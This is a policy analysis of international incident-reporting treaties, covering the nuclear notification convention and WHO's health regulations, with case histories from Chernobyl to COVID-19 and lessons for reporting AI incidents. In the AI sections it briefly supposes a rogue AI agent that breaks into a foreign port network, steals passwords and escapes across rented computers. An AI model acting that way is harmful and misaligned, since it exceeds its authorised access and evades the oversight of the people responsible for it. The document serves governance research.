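The treaty took effect on 27 October 1986, a month after its adoption, because it needed the consent of only three states, and Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway had given theirs on the first day. The Soviet Union ratified it that December, 21 months before the United States. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency now lists 132 states and four international organisations as parties. Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan joined in 2025.

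Several governments recorded complaints as they joined. Italy and Saudi Arabia thought states should report every accident, including those with no effects abroad. India called the treaty defective because it did not oblige nuclear-armed states to report accidents with weapons, and Mauritius regretted the same gap. India ratified anyway, citing public assurances by the five recognised nuclear-weapon states that they would report all accidents, though those states were unwilling to accept this as a legal duty. Britain put its assurance in writing in 1990, saying that it "would in practice notify" others of an accident to military equipment with consequences like those in Article 1.

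### Why governments agreed so quickly

Negotiators finished the text in about four months, but the IAEA had been working on the problem for much longer. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA volume describes earlier attempts, including a draft agreement on emergency assistance that governments abandoned in the 1960s. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United States proposed that government representatives prepare a convention. The IAEA's members expected a binding text to take too long, so the agency first issued advisory guidelines, on assistance in 1984 and on reportable events and information exchange in 1985. When Chernobyl made a treaty politically possible, much of the technical work was already done.

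The IAEA also gave negotiators an existing forum. The Soviet Union was already a member, and experts from both Cold War blocs knew the agency. The Option Space argues that two binding conventions in five months would have been far less likely through any other body. It compares them with the Law of the Sea convention, which took nine years to negotiate, and the Mine Ban Treaty, which took 14 months even with fast-track diplomacy. The comparison is loose because a notification treaty is much simpler than a law for the oceans, but it is hard to see what other body could have brought the Soviet Union and its neighbours together that summer.

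Demand for the two conventions was also strong. Peter Cameron, writing in 1988, saw a sense of common interest among all governments with nuclear plants and those that an accident might affect. Many governments belonged to both groups. Sweden ran its own reactors and lay downwind of other countries' reactors, so it could expect to need a warning one year and perhaps to have to give one in another.

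The treaty also required little of states. Governments excluded their weapons from it, judged for themselves whether an accident was significant, and could reject the court's jurisdiction. Inspections or a fixed reporting threshold would probably have taken much longer to negotiate. Their quick agreement is therefore weak evidence that states were eager to report accidents, because they promised only what most of them expected to find acceptable.

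### The treaty in use

It is unclear whether any state has ever given notice under the mandatory Article 2 of the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. Japan used the voluntary Article 3 even for Fukushima, the most serious accident since Chernobyl.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. *IAEA Activities in Response to the Fukushima Accident* (IAEA, 2011) gives a timeline in universal time. The earthquake struck at 05:46. At 06:42 the IAEA's seismic specialists alerted its emergency staff, who reached Japan's nuclear regulator at 07:21. A message from the regulator at 08:45 mentioned only another plant, Onagawa. At 09:39 the IAEA asked weather centres to model a possible release from Fukushima Daiichi. The first message to mention that plant arrived at 09:45, three hours after its operator had told Japanese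 officials about the power loss.

The delay seems to have come from the confusion of a natural disaster. Japan sent more than 950 messages over the following months. The IAEA's Director General still flew to Tokyo within a week to press for timely information, and the Japanese prime minister promised to improve how it was collected and delivered. Other countries also took their own radiation measurements, and by June 37 of them had sent their data to the IAEA.

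The IAEA notes that Japan provided its information on the Fukushima accident under Article 3 of the Early Notification Convention, which covers accidents outside the mandatory duty to report. Power reactors are plainly on the Article 1 list of covered facilities, so the most likely legal ground is that Japan did not regard the release as significant for the safety of another state. That argument has some basis, because Japan is an island country and much of the material fell into the Pacific. But if it holds, an accident with the highest rating on the international scale, the same as Chernobyl's, can fall outside the duty to report.

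The choice of article made little practical difference, because the IAEA runs its emergency system whether or not anyone invokes the treaty. The system has a 24-hour centre, a manual for messages, a secure website for official contacts and regular exercises. In May 2005, governments and agencies rehearsed their response to an accident at Romania's Cernavoda plant. States have also used the system for events outside the treaty's strict scope.

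In late September and October 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive fission product found in spent reactor fuel, but no state admitted to releasing it. The amounts were too small to endanger anyone in the countries that measured them. France's radiation safety institute used weather data to place the source somewhere between the Volga and the Urals. Russia's weather service then confirmed unusually high readings near Mayak, the site of the concealed 1957 explosion. Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, denied that its facilities were responsible, but most outside specialists came to suspect fuel reprocessing at Mayak.

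Russia might have had a legal defence even if Mayak was the source. The treaty covers fuel reprocessing plants, and the cloud crossed many borders, but a dose too small to matter in Germany or Italy arguably has no "radiological safety significance" there. The counterargument is that the duty also covers a release that *could* be significant, and the plant's operator could not have been sure in the first hours where the cloud would go or how much radioactive material it held. No state took the question to court, and Russia had opted out of the treaty's dispute procedure.

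The explosion at Nyonoksa, a Russian navy test site on the White Sea, could be detected locally but hardly at all abroad. On 8 August 2019 it killed at least five Rosatom employees, and radiation rose briefly in the nearby city of Severodvinsk. City officials published a notice about the increase, then removed it. Two days after the explosion, Rosatom said its staff had been working on an isotope power source for a liquid-fuelled engine. American officials later said a nuclear reaction had caused the explosion during the recovery of a nuclear-powered cruise missile.

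The two accounts have different legal consequences. A missile's reactor is a "nuclear reactor wherever located", so Article 1 would cover it if the release could matter to another state. An isotope source in a weapon does not clearly fit any of the listed uses, because the treaty lists isotope power only for spacecraft. Russia knew which account was true and could withhold the evidence. In the days after the explosion, several Russian stations in the global network for detecting nuclear tests stopped sending data. The official explanation was communication trouble, but outsiders suspected an attempt to hide the measurements. Whatever the cause, a detection network is less reliable when some of its instruments are in the state it is supposed to monitor.

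### Coordination, or concealment that cannot work?

One reading of this record is that nuclear notification is a coordination problem. Other states can detect the radiation, so the home state loses little by reporting, and everyone benefits from one channel and a standard list of what a report should contain. The treaty fits this reading well. It provides contact points and a relay but omits the inspections and penalties that Stein expected in agreements where states are tempted to cheat. A report is still useful after others have detected a release. Forsmark's instruments showed that something had happened, but not how long the fire would burn or how much fuel remained.

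On the other reading, states comply with the treaty only when they cannot conceal an accident. Otherwise, they avoid reporting by relying on the discretion in Article 1 or on the absence of a duty to report nuclear weapons accidents. The table compares the cases.

| Accident | Evidence outside the home state | What the home state did |
|---|---|---|
| Mayak, 1957 | Little that was public | Concealed it for three decades |
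| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Negligible radiation, but heavy press coverage | Shared its regulator's reports with many countries |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Heavy fallout in many countries | Admitted it after almost three days |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Known worldwide within hours | Reported the same day |
| Ruthenium cloud, 2017 | Clear measurements, source inferred | Suspected home state denied it |
| Nyonoksa, 2019 | Very little radiation, some local reports | Gave a partial account |

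The table favours the second reading, though that reading needs adjusting. In 2017, much of Europe measured the cloud, but no state reported an accident. European governments lacked proof of the source, and the harm was not serious enough to make them press for an answer. In the formula for the reporting decision, the chance of discovery should therefore be the chance that others can identify the responsible state, which may be much lower than the chance that they notice something.

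Three Mile Island shows that a state may report an accident that foreign instruments would have missed. The Option Space recounts how the US State Department passed reports to countries including Ireland and Venezuela, seven years before any treaty required it. American journalists were already covering the accident closely, so it was public before radiation could have revealed it. The same was largely true of Fukushima. Since the United States had reported in much the same way without a treaty, it is hard to argue that the treaty caused Japan to report.

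These six cases are not conclusive. Four of them come from the Soviet Union or Russia, so a secretive style of government could explain much of what detection seems to explain. The list also necessarily omits any accident that a state hid and nobody else noticed, so compliance may look better than it is. Still, none of the six shows a state using the treaty to reveal an accident it could have kept secret. The treaty probably makes reports faster and more useful once a government has decided to report or has no choice, but there is little sign that it affects whether a government decides to report.

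The text also suggests that states faced more than a coordination problem. If coordination had been the only problem, they would have had no reason to resist Italy's proposal to report every accident, since announcing a harmless one would have had few downsides. Nuclear-armed states would not have needed an exception. They agreed to report the accidents that were hardest to hide, but kept reporting voluntary for those that would reveal the most.

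### What carries over to AI

The two-step report would suit AI incidents well. In the port case, Northland could say within hours that an agent had entered a foreign network, when it happened and which systems it had touched, and send the technical explanation later. Officials would not have to wait until they were certain. A list modelled on Article 5 could also include only what the affected state needs to defend itself, such as the stolen passwords and the addresses the agent used, and leave out how the agent got in. Northland could send sensitive details in confidence.

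The nuclear treaty's round-the-clock contact points, rehearsals and small number of founding members would transfer almost unchanged to an AI treaty. Three states could start one, as three started the nuclear treaty, but it would do little until the countries with the most capable systems joined. Article 1 is also useful because it makes a state answerable for accidents at companies under its jurisdiction, so a government could not avoid its duty to notify others by pointing out that an AI agent belonged to a private firm.

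Other parts of the nuclear system depend on physical facts that don't apply to AI. A reactor stands in one place, its fallout follows the wind, and laboratories everywhere measure it in the same units. A rogue AI agent may move through rented computers in several countries, and a victim who finds traces of it may not know who built it. Many AI incidents would therefore be more like the ruthenium cloud than Chernobyl, because there would be signs that something had happened but no proof of where it came from. If states behave as they have with nuclear accidents, a reporting duty copied from the 1986 treaty would produce few reports of such incidents.

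Copying Article 1's threshold would make this worse. Northland would have to judge whether a break-in was significant for Southland's security without knowing what else the port's network connects to, and it would have an incentive to decide that it wasn't. A military exception also seems likely, since governments are unlikely to be more open about AI weapons than they were about nuclear ones. The voluntary article and the public promises around it could modestly narrow the gap left by such an exception. India relied on such promises when it ratified, but the accident at Nyonoksa suggests they do not produce a full account when a secret weapon fails.

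AI also lacks the preparation that made the nuclear treaty possible. The Option Space concludes that a disaster is more likely to lead to an agreement if a trusted institution, clear evidence of the cause and a workable solution are already in place. Unlike the IAEA, no AI institution has both technical staff and all the leading powers as members. Governments could still write non-binding guidelines now, as the IAEA did in 1984 and 1985, so that negotiators have a text to start from after a serious incident.

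Article 8 may be the most useful part to copy, though it gets little attention. Most countries that an AI incident could harm have few specialists who could recognise a foreign AI agent in their networks. An international body that helped them set up monitoring would protect them even if the agent's home state didn't report the incident, and the home state would have less to gain from concealing it.

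## How states report disease outbreaks under the health regulations

An AI incident is more like a disease outbreak than a nuclear accident in that other countries can't easily detect it. Radioactive fallout sets off instruments abroad, but a new disease begins with a few patients who seem to have ordinary pneumonia, and for the first weeks only their doctors are in a position to notice anything odd. Governments have also rewritten the disease rules twice after an outbreak went badly, so we can see what the revisions changed.

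### SARS under the old rules

The first known case of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) occurred on 16 November 2002 in Foshan, in southern China's Guangdong province. According to WHO's *Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS)* (2003), the Chinese health ministry first reported the outbreak 87 days later, on 11 February 2003. The ministry counted 305 cases and five deaths. About 30 percent of the sick worked in health care, and the epidemic in the province had peaked the week before.

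Ten days after the report, a doctor who had treated patients in Guangdong checked into a Hong Kong hotel and infected at least 12 other guests and visitors. The disease spread from the hotel to hospitals in Hanoi, Singapore and Toronto. WHO issued a global alert on 12 March, but its team did not get permission to visit Guangdong until 2 April. By 17 May WHO had counted 7,761 probable cases and 623 deaths.

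Some of the delay came from honest confusion, because doctors had never seen the disease and no test for it existed. But local officials also withheld the news for a while, and in April *Time* magazine obtained a letter in which Jiang Yanyong, a Beijing physician, accused the authorities of hiding cases in the capital.

By contrast, Singapore's government sent WHO an urgent message at two in the morning Geneva time on 15 March about a doctor with SARS symptoms who was flying home from New York. WHO identified the flight, and during a stopover in Frankfurt the German authorities took the doctor and two relatives off the plane and isolated them. The case led to no further spread in Germany. Singapore could do nothing by itself about a passenger over the Atlantic, so the help it stood to gain (*a* in the reporting formula) was large. Reporting also did Singapore little harm, since the disease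 had plainly come from somewhere else.

China broke no international rule by waiting to report SARS. WHO's members had adopted the first version of the regulations in 1951, and by 2002 the duty to report covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. SARS was not on the list because it was still unknown. WHO had some warning, because the Global Public Health Intelligence Network, a Canadian program that scans news feeds for signs of disease, had produced some of the earliest alerts about the outbreak in November. But the old regulations did not require governments to answer when WHO asked about a rumour.

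Members had been redrafting the regulations for a decade by then. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO convened to review the response to COVID-19, describes in *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021) how SARS pushed them to finish quickly. They agreed on the new text in 2005, and it took effect in 2007. Negotiators had also finished quickly after Chernobyl, when they could build on years of technical drafting.

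### From the hospital to WHO

The 2005 regulations replaced the short list of diseases with a duty to report any event that may become a "public health emergency of international concern", which was WHO's highest level of alarm until 2025. The duty applies whatever the cause, even if it is unknown. Hospitals and local officials must immediately pass urgent news to national officials, who then have 48 hours to assess it.

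States assess events with a flowchart in Annex 2, the *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events*. They must always report four diseases: smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, human influenza caused by a new subtype, and SARS. For anything else, officials answer four questions and must notify WHO if at least two of the answers are yes.

For example, if the 2005 rules had applied during the Guangdong outbreak in early February 2003, the disease could not have been on the list because it did not yet have a name.

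| Question in Annex 2 | What officials knew in early February 2003 | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the impact on public health serious? | 305 ill, many of them health workers, and five dead | Yes |
| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | Severe pneumonia, with tests negative for influenza | Yes |
| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | Patients were infecting hospital staff in a province next to Hong Kong | Probably |
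| Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Unknown disease in a major exporting region | Probably |

The first two answers are enough to require a report, so China would have had to make one. The day the duty would have begun is harder to name. With one patient in November, an official could fairly have answered no to all four questions. The second answer would have become yes once doctors had ruled out the usual causes, and the first once hospital staff started falling seriously ill. The duty would therefore have begun sometime in the weeks before the actual report. An official who wanted more time could have called each point unproven for a while longer.

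The fourth question makes a report more likely to be compulsory when other countries are likely to react harshly, which is also when reporting does the state the most harm. However, an official who wants to keep quiet for fear of trade bans already believes the answer to that question is yes.

Article 6 then gives the state 24 hours to notify WHO through its **national focal point**, an office that every state must keep reachable at all times. The 24 hours run from the end of the assessment, not from the first sick patient. Under the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*, the 24 hours for a listed disease begin when the case is confirmed. If doctors strongly suspect a case but cannot yet confirm it, the focal point *may* talk to WHO. Although Britain intends to comply with the regulations, its focal point still seeks sign-off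 from the health department before it notifies WHO.

The larger change after SARS was in what WHO could do without waiting for the state to report. Under Article 9 of WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005), it may use information from anyone, including journalists, doctors and other governments, but it must seek confirmation from the state concerned before acting on it. Under the same article, states must inform WHO, within 24 hours if they can, of evidence that a disease is spreading from another country, such as an infected traveller. Under Article 10, a state has 24 hours to acknowledge a request from WHO and supply the public health information it has. WHO must also offer to help assess the danger. If the state declines and the risk is serious enough, WHO may share what it knows with other governments.

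The regulations don't penalise a state for staying silent, but Articles 9 and 10 make silence more awkward. WHO asks about a particular hospital only when it has some evidence, so a refusal to answer looks suspicious and unravelling can begin. An AI treaty with similar articles would let an international body ask Northland about a rumour of the port break-in and expect an answer the next day.

### Wuhan, December 2019 to January 2020

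The new rules faced their hardest test, COVID-19, seventeen years after Foshan. The dates below come mostly from a WHO timeline (2020) and *COVID-19* (2021), the main report of the same Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response. The Lowy Institute's *Timeline of China's COVID-19 Response* adds the arrival of the national team, the police reprimand and the closed conference call.

| Date | In China | At WHO and abroad |
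|---|---|---|
| 24–27 December | Doctors send a sample to a private laboratory, and hospitals alert local health officials | |
| 30 December | Wuhan's health commission sends hospitals two urgent notices, which leak | |
| 31 December | A national team arrives, and Wuhan publishes a bulletin on 27 cases | WHO learns of the outbreak |
| 1–3 January | The Wuhan Institute of Virology sequences nearly the whole genome (2 January), and police reprimand a doctor (3 January) | WHO asks China for information on the 1st and 2nd and receives some on the 3rd |
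| 5 January | A genome from a Shanghai laboratory goes to a public database, which does not yet display it | WHO alerts all governments |
| 11 January | The Shanghai genome becomes public | |
| 13–15 January | Health officials warn of a major event in a closed conference call (14 January) | Thailand and then Japan report infected travellers |
| 20 January | Experts say on television that the virus passes between people | The first WHO mission reaches Wuhan |
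| 22–23 January | Wuhan locks down | WHO's emergency committee meets and cannot agree |
| 30 January | | WHO declares an international emergency, with 98 cases in 18 other countries |

Wuhan's officials seem to have withheld news of the outbreak for about four days. According to Xu (2020), in *Timeline for COVID-19*, the city's health commission heard about a family of three with the disease on 26 December and told the national authorities on the 30th. How much else local officials hid is harder to establish. The Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China* recounts that Li Wenliang, an eye doctor, had traded messages about the cases in an online chat group. The police reprimanded him and accused him of spreading "false rumours", which must have discouraged other doctors from speaking up.

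The official case count also barely changed, from 44 reported cases on 3 January to 41 confirmed ones on the 14th. The second figure includes only confirmed infections, so the flat count does not prove that anyone was suppressing cases, though later research found far more infections than the authorities had recorded at the time. The national team had been in Wuhan since 31 December, so local concealment can explain the last days of December much better than the three weeks that followed.

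China told WHO about the coronavirus outbreak but was slow to share the information WHO needed to assess it. *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (2020), an Associated Press investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, drew on internal documents and recordings of WHO meetings. It found that Chinese authorities withheld the virus's genome for more than a week after three government laboratories had fully decoded it, and released it only after another laboratory had published it. They then took at least two more weeks to give WHO detailed patient data.

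Both delays probably mattered. Laboratories elsewhere needed the genome to build a test, and WHO published its first test protocol on 13 January, two days after the genome came out. On 22 January, WHO's emergency committee had too little information to decide whether to recommend an international alarm. Its members were split the next day, which delayed the decision for another week. The Independent Panel thinks the outbreak probably already met the criteria at the first meeting.

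The most important question was whether the virus passed from person to person. According to the Independent Panel, there were signs by the end of December that this was likely, but no proof. *Comparing the Scope and Efficacy of COVID-19 Response Strategies in 16 Countries* reports that on 11 January an expert from the team Beijing had sent to Wuhan announced that the spread was under control. On 14 January, the day of the closed conference call, WHO tweeted that Chinese investigators had found "no clear evidence of human-to-human transmission". Public confirmation of human-to-human transmission came on 20 January.

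WHO learned of the outbreak without a notification from China. On the morning of 31 December, a Chinese business site reported on one of the leaked notices. ProMED, a website that collects news of outbreaks, posted a machine translation, which WHO's monitoring system picked up. Taiwan's disease control agency also saw media reports and emailed WHO to ask for more information. That afternoon, WHO's office in China read the bulletin on the Wuhan health commission's website. All of this began with documents the commission wrote, and WHO's software for scanning the internet, though good, would have found nothing if nobody in Wuhan had leaked the notice or posted the bulletin.

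WHO has changed its account of that day. In a timeline of April 2020, WHO (2020) wrote that the Wuhan commission had "reported" the cases. In the version that replaced it in June, WHO wrote that its office had "picked up" a statement from the commission's website. The new wording is less flattering to China, because posting a notice on a city website does not count as notifying WHO.

It is also unclear whether China met the 24-hour limit for answering WHO. The Independent Panel dates the formal request under Article 10 to 3 January, in which case China replied the same day. But WHO had asked for information on 1 January, and the Congressional Research Service reports that on 31 December WHO headquarters told its China office to seek verification. A state that wanted to stall could gain two or three days from uncertainty over which request started the 24 hours.

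### China's account and its critics

The Chinese government gave its version of events in a June 2020 white paper, *Fighting COVID-19: China in Action*. *The impact of Public Health Emergency (PHE) on the news dissemination strength* summarises the white paper's timeline, in which a hospital reported unexplained pneumonia to a district health office on 27 December, Wuhan informed the public four days later, and China shared the genome with WHO by about 12 January. By this account, China acted openly and quickly against a disease that nobody understood. The comparison with SARS partly supports this account. China briefed WHO 26 days after the first known case, which Xu dates to 8 December, compared with 87 days in 2003.

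Critics answer that China's reporting should be judged against what its officials already knew. The officials had most of the genome on 2 January and were worried enough to hold a national call on 14 January. The Independent Panel declined to assign blame and described a mix of "early and rapid action" with "delay, hesitation, and denial".

Both sides are right about part of the record, and their accounts are easier to reconcile if we treat the release of each piece of information as a separate decision. After the leak, outsiders were almost certain to discover the outbreak, and Wuhan published its bulletin the same day. Nobody abroad could check the genome or the patient files, and these came late. Government laboratories released their genome sequences only after the Shanghai sequence was public, and China confirmed spread between people a week after Thailand had found its first case. The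 order of events does not prove a motive, because scientists also needed time to be sure. But it matches the nuclear record, in which governments confirmed what others could already see and were slower to disclose the rest.

Still, a government that hides a dangerous virus can hardly expect to keep it secret for good, since it will eventually be discovered. But hiding it gains time, and the government can hope that the outbreak will die out before anyone has to know. Even WHO hoped in March 2003 that SARS might fade as other new diseases had. The managers of an AI company whose agent has escaped may also hope that the problem will end before they have to disclose it. They will sometimes be right, which makes waiting more tempting the next time.

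The Associated Press blamed the delays on tight controls on information and competition within the Chinese public health system, and found no single plan behind them. If that is correct, the incentives that mattered most were those of officials and laboratory directors, who feared their superiors or wanted the credit. Treating China as a single player with a single *c* leaves out these individual incentives, and a treaty between states can do little about them directly.

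WHO had few ways to press for more data. According to The China Project's *COVID-19* (2020), which quotes the investigation, WHO officials praised China's transparency in public because they hoped to get more data, while complaining in private about how little they were getting. This was sensible for a body that depends on a state's goodwill, but it meant that other governments heard only the praise.

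Better reporting would not have been enough on its own, because a warning helps the states that receive it only if they act on it. After the alarm of 30 January, most governments waited to see what would happen, and the Independent Panel calls February 2020 "a lost month".

### The 2024 amendments

*The New IHR Amendments 2024* (NUS Centre for International Law, 2024) recounts that WHO's Executive Board urged members in January 2022 to consider changing the regulations. WHO's compilation of proposals for the negotiators (2023) shows that Russia, Malaysia, India, the United States and New Zealand all wanted a firmer deadline in Article 6, with a 48-hour limit on assessment counted from the moment the focal point receives the information. These governments disagree on most other issues, but each was presumably thinking of outbreaks in other countries.

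The final text omits the limit. In the version published by the Council of the European Union, Article 6 still gives states 24 hours after the assessment to report, but sets no deadline for the assessment itself. The only 48-hour limit is still the one in the annex on national capacities.

Meeting the notification deadline would have gained only a day in Wuhan. Officials in Beijing heard from the city on 30 December. The regulations allow two days for assessment and one for notification, so the deadline was 2 January, and China briefed WHO on 3 January. The more serious delay was in sharing the genome and patient data, which no first notification would have contained. The Independent Panel found some of the duties to share such information "too vague".

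WHO's members adopted the amendments by consensus on 1 June 2024, and they took effect on 19 September 2025, according to WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025). The German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)* lists the main changes: a new, higher level of alarm called a "pandemic emergency", a principle of solidarity and equity, and a mechanism to coordinate funding for countries' health systems. WHO's recommendations remain non-binding. The amendments also create a committee of states to help countries with implementation, but it has no power to punish them.

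*Investigating the barriers and enablers to outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* distinguishes a state's capacity to detect and report an outbreak from its willingness to tell the world. The 2024 amendments to the regulations mostly concern capacity. In Resolve to Save Lives' *Transforming the 2024 amendments to WHO’s International Health Regulations*, the lawyers Cédric Aperce and Roojin Habibi see the changes as a response to ministries that don't work together and offices without enough authority or access to information. The changes could help with delays like the one between Wuhan and Beijing, where the news had to pass from a city to the national government.

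The amendments do little to make states more willing to report, since they barely change the terms of the reporting formula. Other states still decide what penalty, *s*, to impose for hiding an outbreak. The new money could raise *a* for poorer countries, but it funds health systems in general and does not reward reporting. (Whether reporting states should get a share of the resulting vaccines is a separate dispute.) The cost of reactions, *c*, may even rise, since a stronger alert could bring harsher travel bans. WHO is about as likely as before to find out on its own. The amended rules will probably speed up reports from governments that already want to make them, but governments that would rather wait have nearly the same reasons to do so as in January 2020.

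Amendments to the regulations bind every state that does not reject them in time. The most important rejection came from the United States on 18 July 2025, according to New India Abroad's *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules* (2025). The US government objected that the amendments expanded WHO's role in health emergencies and lacked adequate public input. It had already given notice in January 2025 that it would leave WHO a year later. A WHO circular (2024) gave some states on a slower timetable until 19 March 2026 to declare that they could not adjust their laws in time.

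The United States objected to the amendments as a threat to its sovereignty, even though they gave WHO no inspectors and no power to compel anyone. That is a bad sign for any proposal to give an international body the right to question governments about AI incidents. Such a body would need American consent more than almost any other country's, because several of the leading AI companies are based in the United States.

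## What a report costs and earns the state that makes it

The reporting formula depends on how harshly other countries react to a report, how much help the report brings, and what consequences a state faces for hiding an incident. Nobody has measured these for AI, but governments' long history of reporting outbreaks and accidents gives a rough idea of each.

### South Africa and the Omicron variant

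On 24 November 2021, South Africa told WHO that its scientists had found a new variant of the coronavirus. WHO (2021) named the variant Omicron two days later, and later commended South Africa and Botswana. By 28 November, 56 countries had travel measures against the variant, according to WHO figures in China Daily. Some barred arrivals from southern Africa.

In *South Africa’s response to travel restrictions imposed by several countries* (2021), South Africa's foreign ministry, DIRCO, endorsed WHO's plea against "knee-jerk reactions". The ministry also complained that the travel bans were "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing" (SAnews, *SA engaging countries imposing travel bans*). Other countries had found the variant in people with no recent link to southern Africa but did not face the same treatment. Africa CDC, the African Union's public health agency, soon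 counted 635 cases in 37 countries, including 228 in South Africa and 143 in the United Kingdom. A commentary from SAMRC, South Africa's medical research council, compared the episode with SARS, when critics blamed China for withholding the same kind of information.

South Africa's report of Omicron was probably responsible for only part of the harm the travel bans did. The variant was spreading so widely that another country would have found it within days or weeks, and bans on southern Africa might have followed anyway. By reporting first, South Africa brought the bans forward and made itself the obvious target.

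South Africa had reason to expect travel bans when it reported Omicron, because several countries had banned travellers from South Africa after its scientists announced the Beta variant in December 2020. They reported Omicron anyway, and in 2022 they reported two of its offshoots, BA.4 and BA.5. Much of this reporting was done by scientists who routinely published genomes within days and whose incentives differed from a trade minister's. The bans show that reporting can harm a country, but they don't show that this harm stops countries from reporting.

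Article 43 of the health regulations is meant to limit such reactions. A state may go further than WHO recommends, but it must base its measures on scientific evidence and restrict travel and trade no more than reasonably available alternatives that would protect health equally well. If it turns travellers away or delays them by more than a day, it must give WHO its reasons and report the measure within 48 hours. WHO can ask the state to reconsider, and the affected country can ask for talks, but neither can force it to lift a ban.

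In 2021 governments could have tested and quarantined travellers, which makes the blanket bans hard to justify under Article 43. A government could still have argued that tests miss some infections and that even a short delay was worthwhile. *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*, written when the 2005 rules were new, had already expressed doubt that states would obey these limits any better than the old ones. Two weeks after South Africa's report, the airline association IATA (2021) was still calling on governments to lift the bans. It quoted WHO's warning that the bans could harm the global response by "disincentivizing countries to report".

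### Who imposes barriers, and whether they delay reports

When a new H1N1 influenza virus appeared in 2009, WHO recommended on 26 April that no country restrict trade or travel. *Domestic politics and the WHO's International Health Regulations* (Worsnop, 2016) examines why governments impose barriers against expert advice, and records what all 193 WHO members did. Forty-seven imposed barriers, and 42 of those banned imports of pigs, pork or other animal products, although people do not catch influenza from pork.

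Worsnop explains the barriers as political cover. If the disease arrives and kills people, a government that closed the border can say it did what it could. Democracies with weak health systems should need this cover most, since voters can remove their governments and those governments doubt they could contain an outbreak. Worsnop classed a health system as strong if the country could already diagnose type A influenza, which 86 countries could. As predicted, the regressions showed that democracies with weak health systems were more likely to impose barriers and did so sooner, which suggests they were anticipating public fear. Most of the barriers targeted the United States, and the prospect of offending it did not prevent them.

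This is a correlation from a single pandemic, and one laboratory test is a rough measure of a health system. But the explanation is plausible, and it suggests that lowering the cost of reporting by treaty will be hard. Ministers who impose a ban answer to voters at home, while most of the damage falls on foreigners. Harm also occurs when only a minority of governments defy WHO's advice. About three-quarters followed it in 2009, and Mexico, where the outbreak began, still lost $2.3 billion in trade that spring.

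*Provoking Barriers* (Worsnop, 2017) argues that declaring an international emergency can provoke travel and trade barriers if states face no penalty for defying WHO's advice. It notes that close to a quarter of states defied that advice during the 2014 Ebola outbreak. *The Unintended Consequences of Information Provision* (Worsnop, Grépin and colleagues, 2022) explores a similar explanation for border closures during the COVID-19 pandemic.

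It is harder to establish whether the fear of barriers delays reports. In *Concealing Disease*, Worsnop compared two explanations for delays in reporting outbreaks between 1996 and 2014: states could not detect outbreaks quickly, or they did not want to report them. Worsnop found that unwillingness contributed to the delays, so better laboratories alone may not end them. The data can't include outbreaks that states hid successfully, so the study may understate concealment. On the other hand, states with more trade to lose also differ from other states in ways that no regression fully captures.

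*Empowered by Information* (Ge, 2025), a later test, starts from the observation that countries face different reactions when they report. In its model, a country with close ties to the major Western powers gets more help and fewer bans, because a ban on a close partner also hurts the country that imposes it. An isolated country gets severe bans and little help, so it keeps quiet unless WHO can publish the news without its consent. The 2005 regulations gave WHO that power, so if the model is right, they should have increased reporting mostly among isolated countries.

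Ge collected 2,874 outbreak notices from WHO's website and counted them by year for 151 countries from 1996 to 2019. Ge measured a country's isolation by how far its votes in the UN General Assembly differed from those of the United States. After 2005, countries that voted less like the United States reported more outbreaks relative to those that voted more like it. Voting distance from China or Russia made no such difference. The result held when Ge accounted for outbreaks recorded in a separate medical database, and also when Ge excluded notices that showed no sign of the government's cooperation.

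The direction of this effect is more convincing than its size. The estimate is more than four times as large when the analysis allows each country its own curved trend over time as when it doesn't. The new rules also applied to everyone at once, which left no unaffected group for comparison, and they came soon after SARS, when WHO first issued warnings without a state's consent. Some governments may have concluded from SARS alone that secrecy no longer worked.

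### Help in return for a report

The best evidence that rewards affect reporting comes from meningitis in Africa. After an outbreak at the 1987 pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to be vaccinated, and its officials reportedly focused on travellers from countries where the disease was common. A country that reported cases could therefore make the pilgrimage harder for its own people. In 1996, after a large epidemic, WHO and its partners began to supply subsidised vaccine to countries that could show their weekly cases had passed a threshold.

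Laxminarayan and colleagues tracked which of 54 African countries reported any meningitis cases. Under the Saudi rules, an additional 5 percent of them stopped reporting each year, compared with the earlier trend. Once the vaccine was available, the share that reported rose by about 6 percentage points a year. Measles reports, which neither policy should have affected, showed no significant change. Comparing meningitis with measles weakens the evidence that the Saudi rules reduced reporting and slightly strengthens the evidence that the vaccine increased it.

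The fall was steepest outside the "meningitis belt", the 21 countries with a history of epidemics. This is consistent with governments hiding cases, because a country that rarely has meningitis can more believably claim to have none. WHO introduced a standard reporting method along with the vaccine, which may account for part of the rise. But that method should have helped most inside the belt, and reporting grew more outside it. Laxminarayan and colleagues caution that observational data cannot prove causes. Still, reporting moved in both directions as the incentives changed, which is stronger evidence than a single change would be.

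Few rewards are tied closely to a report. Under the nuclear assistance convention of 1986, a state can ask any other party for help, directly or through the IAEA. The others must promptly decide whether they can provide it, but they may refuse or ask for payment. The state that asks keeps control of the work on its territory, and both sides must protect any confidential information they learn. Brazil sought help under the convention in 1987, after scrap collectors in Goiânia broke open an abandoned radiotherapy machine in an accident that killed four people. By then the authorities were checking more than 100,000 residents for contamination, so the accident was already public.

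WHO mostly offers expertise to a country that reports an outbreak. Ge points out that donors earmark most of WHO's voluntary funding, which leaves little that WHO can choose to spend on that country.

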